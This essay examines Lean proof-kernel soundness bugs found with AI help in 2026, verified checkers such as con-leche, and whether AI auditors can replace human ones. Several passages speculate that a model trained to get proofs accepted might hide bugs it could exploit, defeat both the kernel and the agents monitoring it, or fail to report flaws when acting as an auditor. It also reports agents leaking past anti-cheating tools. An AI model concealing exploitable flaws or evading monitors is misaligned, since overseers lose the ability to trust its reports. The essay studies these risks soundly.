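The search continued in August, and on August 24 de Moura published a second postmortem, about the "kernel soundness bug hunt". The August 21 release notes describe two more soundness bugs that involved OpenAI's internal models.

The first bug was in how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and chained them together, so it would confirm that a equals c only if it had already tested the other two equalities. All three equalities were true, but the result now depended on the order of the tests, and an OpenAI agent found two different ways to turn this inconsistency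 into a proof of False. The developers replaced the chain with a plain list of past results. Nanoda rejected both bogus proofs.

The second bug, in August, was in how the kernel distinguishes propositions from data, which it has to treat differently. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as if it wasn't one instead of rejecting the input. The then-current version of nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, but the developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug. In July, lean4lean had failed where an up-to-date nanoda would have succeeded.

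The fix for this bug also needed a second attempt. Another file in the kernel had its own copy of the faulty test, so correcting the shared version left that copy unchanged. Someone had written in a comment in that file that the code should use the shared version, but nobody had made the change.

The August release also fixed two problems beneath the kernel. One was a counter in Lean's memory management that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and someone could have extended the resulting corruption into a proof of False. The other was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Old versions of GMP give wrong answers in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used an old version. Neither problem affects a checker that avoids the faulty component. In April, Gopinathan had found a different memory fault in Lean's runtime while fuzzing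 a verified compression program, which means feeding it strange inputs to see whether it would break. He describes the fault in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

Finally, in September the security company Trail of Bits displayed a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had marked with blue ticks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, and states that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

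### Who did what

The table puts these cases side by side. A dash means unknown, and shouldn't be read as "no".

| Fault | Who or what found it | Who diagnosed or assessed it | Who repaired it | How long it took | Did an independent checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Rocq bugs (March) | A researcher using Claude | The researcher, with some help from Rocq's developers | – | – | – |
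| Check missing for one kind of declaration (Lean, July) | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's developers assessed its reach | Lean's developers | – | –; Comparator users were safe |
| Collatz bug (Lean, July) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Gopinathan | De Moura's team; Breitner reviewed | Three days from publication to report, then one hour to a fix; follow-up released August 21 | Current nanoda yes; week-old nanoda and lean4lean no |
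| Further kernel mistakes (Lean, July) | Selsam with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | Lean's developers sorted them by seriousness | Lean's developers | All fixed by August 1 | Nanoda caught all of them |
| Chained equality answers (Lean, August) | Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | – | Lean's developers | Fix released August 21 | Nanoda yes |
| Propositions mistaken for data (Lean, August) | Selsam submitted an exploit by OpenAI's internal models | – | Lean's developers, in two steps | Fix released August 21 | Nanoda no; lean4lean probably yes |
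| Memory counter and GMP (Lean, August) | – | – | Lean's developers | Fix released August 21 | Yes, if the checker doesn't use the faulty component |
| String function (Lean, September) | Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6 | Trail of Bits | – | Fixed in the first test version of Lean 4.34 | –; the fault was outside the kernel |

The last column bears on Paulson's remark of July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura published a batch of them, but nanoda "caught" these bugs only in the sense that it rejects the bogus proofs. There is no sign that anyone found any of the bugs by running two checkers on an ordinary proof and seeing them disagree, so the kind of case Paulson had in mind may still never have happened.

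### Are the experts becoming optional?

One could read the table as showing that AI now finds the faults and is replacing the experts. AI had a part in almost every discovery, and the experts had had plenty of time to find these bugs themselves. Brossard (2026) says in a security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that the Collatz bug was in every version of Lean 4 until the fix. De Moura wrote when the bug became public that "this is going to keep happening".

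It makes sense that models are good at finding kernel bugs. In most software, someone has to judge whether odd behaviour is a bug. But if a kernel accepts a proof of False, the bug is real, and no expert has to confirm it. A model can therefore try many ideas and report only the ones that work, which is roughly what OpenAI's agent did when it produced two exploits for the equality bug.

AI can also fix the faults it finds. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes an automated pipeline that validated 948 security holes in Linux and wrote a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per hole. There is no obvious reason a similar pipeline couldn't work for proof checkers, and people disagree about whether AI should take over the auditing altogether.

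The other reading is that AI produces candidates, and a handful of experts diagnose, repair and judge them. This fits the Collatz bug well. A bogus disproof was public for three days before Gopinathan showed what was wrong with it, and the developers then needed only an hour to propose a fix. Diagnosis took longer than repair, although nobody has said how much of those three days anyone spent working on it. Once Gopinathan had isolated the fault, others could follow much more easily, and by August 2 Brossard had built his own demonstration, a proof that 0 = 1.

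De Moura's account of the July events names just ten people, including himself and one credited only with commenting on the draft. The ten include the developers of all three checkers. The repair took only an hour because people who knew that part of the kernel were available that day.

This reading is limited because credit lines name people without showing how the work was divided. Gopinathan may have used AI to shrink the disproof, and the developers may have used it to write the fix. The experts also write the postmortems, so they would naturally notice what experts did. The record is therefore good evidence of who took responsibility for each repair, but weaker evidence of who could have done it.

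Some repairs needed a second attempt. The first Collatz fix missed a related case, which Adjedj raised. The fix for the proposition bug missed a copy of the same code. One of the changes that followed Selsam's search added more checks of the general kind that had been missing in Hulin's bug. A proof of False shows that a kernel has a fault, but nothing comparable shows that the fault is gone. When a known exploit stops working, the developers may have removed the cause or only blocked one route to it. To tell which, someone has to know what the code was supposed to guarantee.

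AI may also help test repairs. After the first repair of the proposition bug, the developers added an exploit generated by OpenAI's models as a further test. But if a model fails to break a repair, that shows only that this particular model didn't find a way with the effort it spent.

On balance, the second reading fits the events of July and August better, if we add that the experts also did some of the finding. Kumar had worked on verified compilers and Selsam had written a checker, so their results don't show what a beginner could achieve with AI. Trail of Bits is a partial counterexample, since its expertise is in security rather than logic, but the fault it found was in a string function and took no type theory to recognise.

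This picture could change with a single well-documented case in which an AI system found, explained and repaired a kernel bug, the maintainers accepted the repair without having to understand the fault, and later attacks failed to reopen it. None of the Lean cases is known to fit that description. In response to the July bugs, de Moura wrote that his team was contacting and supporting experts who could find further bugs, build new kernels or work on the theory. He has an interest in saying so, because he heads an organisation that depends on such people, but he also readily admits how good AI is at attacking his software.

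### The bugs nobody found

The table includes only faults that somebody found and reported, which may make the safeguards look better than they are. The Collatz disproof was about the most conspicuous false theorem anyone could have published. Experienced people were bound to look at it, and most would have been suspicious from the start. If the same bug had supported a dull but plausible lemma in the middle of a long AI-written proof, there would have been much less reason to look. A bug that every checker shares would be harder still to notice. De Moura asks users to write to his team if the kernels disagree about a proof, but kernels that share a bug would all agree.

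Someone who finds a bug may also prefer to keep it secret. A model trained to get its proofs accepted wouldn't report one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which announces a public wager about bogus AI-generated proofs, discusses the risk of a model that has learned through training to defeat both the kernel and the agents that monitor it. Such a model could probably fool many people too. The better it was at this, the less likely the bugs it exploited would be to appear in a table like the one above.

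The bug counts also depend on where people looked. HOL Light has no row in the table, and Paulson would attribute this to its small, simple kernel. He recommends it, along with its relative HOL4, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. But the table can't confirm that explanation, because it doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break HOL Light in 2026. We also can't conclude from seven Rocq bugs and a similar number in Lean that the two systems are equally reliable. All the Lean bugs are mistakes in code rather than flaws in the logic. That may be because the logic is fine, which the consistency proofs give good reason to believe, or partly because these models were searching code.

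Two teams could estimate how many bugs are left in a kernel by searching the same version without comparing notes. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, and see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. If each team found ten bugs and five were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 5, or 20, of which the teams would have found 15. The estimate would probably be too low, because teams using similar models would tend to find the same bugs and miss the same ones. The searches of 2026 can't be used for such an estimate, because Lean's developers fixed each bug as soon as they heard about it, and the next search was of a different kernel.

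## Independent and verified checkers, and what they leave for people to read

Running a second checker can guard against errors in the first. Lean users can now choose from dozens of checkers, and since October 2026 Lean has included some with a machine-checked proof that they never accept a proof of a false statement. If such tools can do everything an auditor does, the second premise of the argument for keeping auditors is false.

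### Thirty-six checkers

In a February 2026 post on the Lean forum, Breitner counted five checkers for Lean, three of them complete. By early December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them, listed 36. One is written in COBOL and another in TeX, which mathematicians normally use to typeset papers.

The Arena tests whether each checker rejects 97 invalid proofs and accepts 150 valid ones. A checker can also decline a proof that uses features it doesn't support. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Eleven get all 247 right, including the official kernel, which needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib. Nano-lean, a checker written in Rust, is just as accurate on these tests and needs about one minute.

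The scores measure how well checkers handle known faults. After the Collatz bug, de Moura's team added the exploit to the Arena so that developers of other checkers could immediately see whether theirs had the same fault. But a perfect score is little evidence that a checker is free of bugs nobody has thought to test for.

The 36 entries also give a user fewer than 36 independent checks. Judging by their names, eight are variants of other entries. For example, there are three versions of a checker called tenet and two of the official kernel. An earlier entry was a copy of nanoda with one shortcut added, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. Kiota seems more independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes it as written from scratch, and it recomputes some facts about data types instead of trusting the export file for them.

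Carneiro derived Lean4lean from the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original. In July it turned out to share the Collatz bug. Someone who ports a program follows its steps, so a check missing from the original will also be missing from the port unless they notice. If they work from a description of the logic instead, they have to decide afresh what needs checking, so their mistakes will probably be different.

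Using checkers with different faults protects well against accidents, since a proof written in good faith would have to hit a fault in each one by chance. It protects less well against an attacker, who can look for a fault in each checker and try to exploit them together in one proof. The Collatz disproof got past two checkers this way. The release note from Lean (2026) attributes this to the kind of bug in the kernel, which left one spot completely unchecked. Many other pairs of faults would be harder to combine. For example, if one checker mishandles text and another mishandles recursion, a proof that exploits the first fault will usually fail in the second checker.

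In slides from Lean (2026), the developers argue for a variety of checkers because "disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". Paulson knew of no such case. The faults that de Moura credited nanoda with catching in July aren't an example, because an AI model found them first. But an up-to-date nanoda would have protected anyone who used it to check a bogus proof that exploited one of those faults.

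That protection matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a proof, and I think Paulson undervalues it. He is right that it has a drawback, as the exported Riemann proof takes up 62 gigabytes.

A second checker also creates work for experts, because somebody has to interpret the disagreements. Lean4lean currently rejects seven of the Arena's valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. A user who ran only lean4lean might conclude that the proof was flawed. The Arena counts the rejection as lean4lean's mistake, a judgment that takes some knowledge of the logic. A majority vote wouldn't settle such questions reliably, because on the Collatz bug the official kernel and lean4lean were both wrong and the current nanoda was right.

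### Less in the kernel

Paulson would rather have a kernel with less in it to go wrong. In Lean, for example, a user can define the even numbers by declaring that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. The kernel contains code that accepts such declarations and produces the matching principle of induction. A bug in that code may allow a proof of False.

In Isabelle, the same definition starts from a function F on sets of numbers:

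F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}

A larger X never gives a smaller F(X), and a standard theorem guarantees that any function with this property has a smallest set E with F(E) = E, which here is the set of even numbers. Because E is the smallest, any set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2 must include all of E, which gives the induction rule. Every step is an ordinary inference from the axioms, so a bug in the code that automates the construction leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem. Recursive functions take more work because Isabelle has to prove that a function satisfying the equations exists.

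Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Paulson did some of that work in the 1980s, when he built recursive functions inside a type theory that had only simple forms of recursion. Years later he found a paper that wrongly cited him for extending the theory with recursion, as if that were the only way to do it.

He isn't sure why type theories like Lean's seem to need so much built in. A tool that Breitner released weeks later, in August, gives part of an answer. It starts from five basic inductive types, such as equality and the natural numbers, constructs every kind of inductive type Lean allows, and proves that the results obey the right rules. So in Lean, too, these types can be constructed instead of built in. But Lean's kernel applies the rules of a built-in type automatically while it computes, whereas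 a constructed type obeys some of them only as theorems, which a proof has to invoke. Mathlib relies on the automatic version throughout.

De Moura defends proof terms because of a different danger, hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. An LCF kernel shares its process with all the untrusted code and relies on the programming language to keep them apart. Adams could rename "true" to "false" in HOL Light because OCaml failed to isolate the kernel from other code. With a proof term, a separate program that has never run any of the attacker's code can check the proof.

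Neither man's argument removes the need for an auditor. A kernel as small as HOL Light's would need much less auditing, which is a serious advantage if auditors are scarce. But Mathlib and the enormous AI-written libraries that build on it are in Lean, and I don't expect anyone to port them to another system.

### A theorem about the checker

Some of Lean's developers wanted a checker that nobody would have to audit line by line. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the real fix for the summer's bugs "was always clear" and was a checker proved to accept only valid proofs. Carneiro had been working on one for years, and Breitner wondered if there was a quicker way to get one.

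Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each step as it ran. He asked Claude on July 30, two days after Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, to add a small second proof system, for set theory, to nanoda. Every Lean expression e would stand for a set, written [e]. Whenever the checker concluded that e has type t, it would also have to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. Whenever it treated two expressions as equal, it would have to prove that they stand for the same set. Breitner calls this a "verifying" checker. It would provide a guarantee for each proof it accepted, but not for the program as a whole.

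After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. For example, simplifying "the function x ↦ x + 1, applied to 3" to "3 + 1" is valid in set theory only if 3 is in the function's domain. A normal checker doesn't test this, because the expression has already passed a type check, but this checker had to test it again for the set-theoretic proof. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax", and he eventually abandoned the approach. The tool for constructing inductive types was a by-product.

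Con-leche, which came next, is a verified checker. It has been proved that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This one proof covers every possible input, so the program doesn't need to justify its results as it runs. De Moura reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner.

A model assigns sets to everything in the environment (all the definitions and theorems accepted so far) so that all the rules hold. The type of natural numbers becomes the set {0, 1, 2, …}, and a function type becomes a set of functions. A proposition becomes a set with one member if it is true and the empty set if it is false. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the set assigned to that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. So con-leche can't accept such a proof. By the same reasoning, any theorem it does accept stands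 for a set with a member, so the theorem is true in the model.

A programming mistake like the one behind the Collatz bug should make a theorem of this kind impossible to prove. If con-leche skipped the same check, nothing would guarantee that the unchecked expression stood for a member of the right set, and the proof would fail at that step. This protection doesn't slow the checker down. De Moura found that con-leche executes about 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

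The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular, because con-leche was written in response to bugs in that kernel. The risk is limited, since con-leche's theorem could be false only if the official kernel had a bug that this particular proof exploits, and other programs can check the proof too. One of the Arena's tests is a 669-megabyte file called "con-leche", apparently an export of the checker and its proof, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it. Con-leche is one of the 27, but its acceptance is not evidence, since a program that accepted everything would also accept its own proof. Acceptance by nanoda and kiota is better evidence. These independent checks are valuable because they support the one proof on which many others may come to depend.

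Con-leche's theorem concerns an algorithm, so it doesn't rule out faults in the compiler or the runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler and runtime. He used a tool called Aeneas to prove in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both languages' tools, so he recommends checking a proof with both programs. But con-ron relies on con-leche's theorem, so it isn't an independent check on that theorem. Both programs may also depend on LLVM, which Lean and Rust normally use to produce machine code.

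### Verified checkers elsewhere

Carneiro (2024) wrote his checker, *Lean4Lean*, in Lean so that he could state and prove theorems about it there. It ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. As of August 2026, his proof of consistency didn't yet cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says finishing this part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the whole verification within a few months, and by December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

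Because lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel, it is a poor independent check on that kernel, but verifying lean4lean is more informative. If some step can't be proved correct for lean4lean, the kernel that everybody uses may well have a fault.

Other proof assistants have similar projects. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, "the ultimate" choice for anyone whose main concern is soundness. Candle is built on CakeML, the verified compiler that Kumar helped create, so its guarantee covers lower levels of the software than con-leche's. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, formalises Rocq's type theory in Rocq and includes a verified checker for much of it. It didn't prevent the seven soundness bugs of March because they were in Rocq's ordinary kernel, and a verified checker protects only the people who run it.

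### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof about five weeks after de Moura announced con-leche. Sutherland timed the checks on the exported proof. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. Lean4lean checked the 175,187 compiled files one at a time. It stopped checking five of them when it reached its default step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

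The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche did support it. Declining a proof doesn't affect soundness, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept every valid proof. But anyone who saw two verified checkers fail to accept the most famous proof of the year had to know that declining a proof is different from rejecting it. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof. They cited the two verified checkers in response to the worry that Lean's logic itself might have flaws.

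Checking the export with other programs also dealt with a bug in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the proof. Trail of Bits had found in September that every stable version up to and including that one had the faulty text function behind its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug can't affect nanoda, which is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions for con-leche use Lean 4.36.0, which has the fix.

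### What is left to read

Somebody who relies on con-leche doesn't have to read its code, the proof about it, or any of the 17 million lines. The table lists what they still have to read. The sizes are order-of-magnitude guesses based on how long such definitions usually are, except for the official kernel's 5,000 lines.

| What a person must read or assume | What could be wrong with it | Rough size | Who could judge it |
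|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem about con-leche | It might concern a different function or version from the one that ran, or be trivially true | A few lines, plus hundreds for the definitions of Lean's expressions and declarations | A Lean user who knows some type theory |
| The model | It might give Lean's types the wrong meaning | Hundreds to a few thousand lines | Someone with graduate-level logic |
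| The consistency of set theory | The axioms might contradict each other | About a page of axioms | Set theorists, though nobody can settle it |
| The kernel that checked con-leche's proof | A soundness bug that this proof exploits | 5,000 lines for the official kernel | Kernel experts, or several independent checkers |
| The code that exports and reads proofs | The checker might receive a different theorem | Perhaps a few thousand lines | Programmers with security experience |
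| Compilers, runtimes and hardware | The computer might not run the program faithfully | Millions of lines, plus the chips | Specialists in each, none of whom can read it all |

The first row matters most, and checking it is much like a statement audit. If Claude had defined "has a model" so loosely that every environment has one, the official kernel and every other checker would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Someone has to read the definitions and check that they mean what de Moura says they mean.

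Readers also have to check which program the correctness theorem is about. Sutherland used con-leche's `--verified` mode for the main check, but he used a separate development branch to compare the theorem being checked with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Readers would want to know how much of that branch's code the correctness proof covers.

How carefully the reader must study the model depends on the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, knowing that Lean's logic is consistent is nearly enough. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation with whole numbers never turns up a counterexample. If there were a counterexample, Lean could in principle carry out the calculation, prove the hypothesis false, and combine this with Alpöge's proof to prove False. The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, has no known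 equivalent claim of this kind. A consistent system could in principle prove it even if it were false, so the reader would also need to know that the model gives the natural numbers their usual meaning.

The assumption about set theory in con-leche's theorem could only be replaced with another that Lean can't prove, even with a cleverer checker. If Lean could prove, without assumptions, that a checker for its full logic never accepts False, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. I don't find this very worrying. Set theorists have worked with the large infinite sets in question for most of a century without finding a contradiction, and a human auditor can't offer stronger assurance than that.

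The fourth row again requires kernel experts, but they have much less to do than they would without verified checkers. With con-leche, they mainly have to worry about whether one existing proof exploited the kernel, rather than every way in which any future proof might. If that proof is sound, con-leche can check the rest.

Verified checkers remove much of the need for auditors who know both type theory and the details of the kernel's code. These auditors are the hardest to train, and their knowledge goes out of date fastest. The remaining work calls more for logicians who can read a formal definition critically. Part of that work needs doing only once, as long as the theorem and its definitions stay the same.

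The developers' current work on the kernel includes revising the logic. If only the program and its proof change, nobody needs to read the theorem again. But if a revision changes the rules of the logic, the definitions behind the theorem may have to change too, and then somebody must check that they still mean the right thing. According to de Moura, Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels, partly to make this kind of checking easier.

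### Proofs without a human reader

Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, chose the approach and recognised why the first one was too slow. But if the theorem is the right one and the kernel correctly accepted its proof, con-leche is sound no matter who supervised Claude or how closely.

In the project described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verified checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, the formal statements of what each checker must guarantee, but Philipp writes that "no human reviews the generated code or proofs."

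The checkers are for automated solvers, not for Lean. A typical solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for a way to satisfy them all. If it finds one, anybody can confirm it. If it answers that there is none, there is nothing to look at, so the solver has to supply a certificate. Take these four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true and the second requires y to be false, so x must be true. But then the third and fourth conditions contradict each other in the same way. A certificate lists these two steps and the conditions each step uses, and a small program can confirm the certificate without searching. The agents wrote two such programs for nearly every type of certificate, one in Isabelle and one in Rust, and proved that each program accepts a certificate only if the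 solver's answer is right.

The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries in one evaluation. The project also uncovered soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which de Moura created before Lean. When Philipp's team planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack. The tools meant to stop agents from cheating had six leaks, which the team fixed.

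The correctness proof for one checker originally covered its reasoning but not the last step, in which it prints the verdict. By deliberately altering the program, the project found that swapping two instructions would make it print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, and that the altered program would still pass verification. The final version extends the correctness proof to cover the printing step. A careful human reader might have spotted the gap, but automated tests did find it, which is a point in favour of leaving people out.

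Philipp's approach would be harder to apply to a checker for Lean. Any programmer can review the line or two that defines what it means for a list of conditions to have no solution, but the corresponding specification for con-leche involves all of Lean's logic and a model of it in set theory. Philipp also says that freezing a specification after review protects it from later tampering but can't make it correct, and that users still have to trust the human review. They also have to trust Isabelle's kernel, on which every specification in the project depends. Other people wrote that kernel and have studied it for decades, but Philipp's checkers can't show that it is correct.

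## Whether AI auditors can replace human ones

AI agents wrote Philipp's checkers and proved them correct, so they could presumably audit a checker too. They are also faster and more readily available than human auditors, so if they can do the job, there is little point in training more people for it.

### The case for replacement

The best evidence for AI auditors comes from ordinary software, where AI has found faults that people overlooked for decades. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find several faults in Linux that an attacker could exploit from another computer, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Carlini had never found a fault of this kind before, but now, he said, "I have a bunch". Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes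 a similar search at Microsoft that has led Linux's developers to merge 38 fixes. In eight cases, the team showed how an ordinary user could take full control of the machine.

If AI can find old faults in code that many programmers have read, it should also find them in Lean's kernel, which few people know well, and it did so in the summer of 2026.

AI auditors can also repeat a search whenever the models improve. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe doing this with OpenVM, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. Their team's AI auditor, zkao, found a critical soundness bug in one of OpenVM's libraries. The bug let a dishonest user forge equations that other programs relied on. zkao also supplied a small working demonstration, so a person needed only a quick look to decide that the bug was worth reporting. Chaliasos and Pham have a reason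 to advertise zkao, but they stress that people confirmed the bug and worked out what it affected.

When an AI searches software for bugs, sorting its findings usually takes a long time. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation set AI agents to search the software behind its cryptocurrency network. They found a fault that let an outsider crash machines on the network. According to the news outlet Unchained, finding bugs took little of the effort, and most of it went into separating real bugs from ones that only looked real. AI auditors of proof checkers can avoid most of this sorting, because a proof of False can be confirmed without an expert.

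The quantity of formal mathematics is a weaker argument for AI auditors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mentions a project that Jared Lichtman launched in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Lichtman asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. Someone reading one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 139,000 years to read them. That is a good reason to let machines check proofs, but it has little to do with auditing the checkers. At the same speed, a person would finish Lean's 5,000-line kernel in under an hour and a half. Understanding it takes far longer, but the kernel doesn't grow with the library.

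AI auditors have also failed. *The Industrialization of Noise* cites a May 2026 report by Juliet Meza on a class of attacks on Lean that, according to the report's title, AI reviewers "(Mostly) miss". But much stronger models came out within months, so anyone who defends human auditors because AI is bad at finding faults will probably have to keep revising the argument. The better arguments for keeping human auditors would hold even if AI found more faults than humans did.

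### Who checks the auditor?

Relying on an AI auditor seems only to move the problem back a step, because the auditor is itself a program. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton make this kind of argument against Lean. They write that unless people can verify every link in the chain of software behind a Lean proof, the proof is only "a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script".

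They rely on a lecture published in 1984 by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, which described how to hide a back door where no reader of the code would find it. A compiler turns the source code that people read into the machine code that a computer runs. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the alteration. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both into the new copy whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version and then deletes both alterations from the source code. Every later compiler built with the doctored one will still contain them, but they won't appear in the source code of the compiler or the password program.

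In September, Lean had a related but accidental fault, which allowed the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By definition, one function returned an empty piece of text, but its compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean could compute the answer either way, so it could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Reading the definition would not have revealed the problem. Trail of Bits reports that a Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory fault involved after about 90 minutes, but the mismatch took five days to repair.

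Thompson was right that reading source code isn't enough, but there is a way out of his paradox, which DeMillo and Lipton call "inescapable". In the 2000s David A. Wheeler worked out a test for doctored compilers. You compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been doctored, the final output should match it exactly. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to doctor the unrelated compiler in a matching way. De Moura has a similar reason for recommending that people run con-leche together with its Rust translation.

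The demand to verify every link would also rule out human referees and auditors, who are links themselves and whose brains nobody can inspect. DeMillo and Lipton's own example of healthy mathematics is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and by their account mathematicians took another hundred years to settle which solids it covers. They tell the story to show that definitions need human debate, but it also shows that mathematicians worked for a century with a weak link.

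In practice the regress stops wherever people can test a claim without trusting whoever made it. If an AI finds a soundness bug, it can provide a proof of False for anyone to run. If it writes a verified checker, it can provide a theorem about the checker, and a logician can read the statement. People can also read the justification for the underlying logic, which Bresolin and Mamino tie to set theory in a theorem with an ordinary mathematical proof. But an AI that searches a kernel for a month and finds no bugs can provide almost nothing for people to test. The regress is therefore a real problem when an AI reports that it found no bugs, which is the verdict most people want from an audit.

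### Faults that both auditors miss

The obvious way to test a clean report is to get a second report from another auditor. How much this helps depends on how different the two auditors are, as a variant of the fish-counting calculation shows.

Suppose a kernel has 20 faults, but nobody knows the number. One auditor finds 12, and a second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. If they find faults independently, the second auditor has probably found about half of all the faults, because she found half of the first auditor's 12. That gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which is correct. Together the auditors have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they can estimate that about four are left.

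Now suppose the auditors are AI models with similar training, which tend to look in the same places, and the overlap is 9.

| | Independent habits | Shared habits |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first auditor | 12 | 12 |
| Found by the second auditor | 10 | 10 |
| Found by both | 6 | 9 |
| Different faults found | 16 | 13 |
| Estimated total | 20 | about 13 |
| Actual total | 20 | 20 |
| Faults missed | 4 | 7 |

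Each auditor has done as well as before, but together they have found fewer faults, and the estimate has fallen to the number found, which leaves out the seven they missed. The calculation estimates only how many faults auditors of this kind can find. With two identical auditors, it would always suggest that no faults were left.

A slower auditor with different habits can correct this. Suppose a person searches the same kernel and finds only 5 faults. If those are a fair sample of the 20, about 3 will be among the 13 that the models found, and the new estimate is 13 × 5 / 3, or about 22. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, but it shows that the models missed a good many faults, so the person's search is useful even though it found half as many as the weaker model did.

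Whether AI auditors share blind spots to this extent is an empirical question. DeMillo and Lipton think proof checkers do, and blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's acceptance of the Collatz disproof. De Moura's postmortem contradicts them, since the two kernels had unrelated bugs. Lean4lean would have been a better example, because it inherited the fault along with the code.

Some evidence suggests that different methods miss different faults. The fault in Linux escaped human readers for 23 years, so people evidently miss some faults that Claude catches. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, reports that formal verification of its software exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting. This is the company's own account, and it supports combining AI review with proof more than it supports using human reviewers.

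A defender of AI auditors could therefore propose getting variety without humans, by using models from several companies, testing the kernel automatically with strange inputs, and trying to prove it correct. This would help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same few papers on how proof checkers work, so they may miss the same faults. A researcher could test this by planting 20 faults in a copy of a kernel and comparing which ones people and models miss. Until someone does, it seems unwise to assume that the models' misses are independent.

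### Auditors with a stake in the result

Claude wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs checked in Lean, and its internal models have searched Lean's kernel for bugs. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI did anything improper, but a listed company could not have its accounts audited by the same party that prepared them.

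The conflict of interest could affect either the company or the model. A company might be slow to announce a fault that undermined its most famous result. A model trained to get its own proofs accepted might, when used as an auditor, not report a flaw that it had found and could exploit.

Neither possibility matters when the auditor reports a fault, because other people can run the exploit. OpenAI reported several bugs in the checker on which its own proofs depend, and others could confirm them without trusting OpenAI. Human auditors have interests too. The bug behind Kumar's bogus disproof was real, although by one account he released the disproof as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that he helped write.

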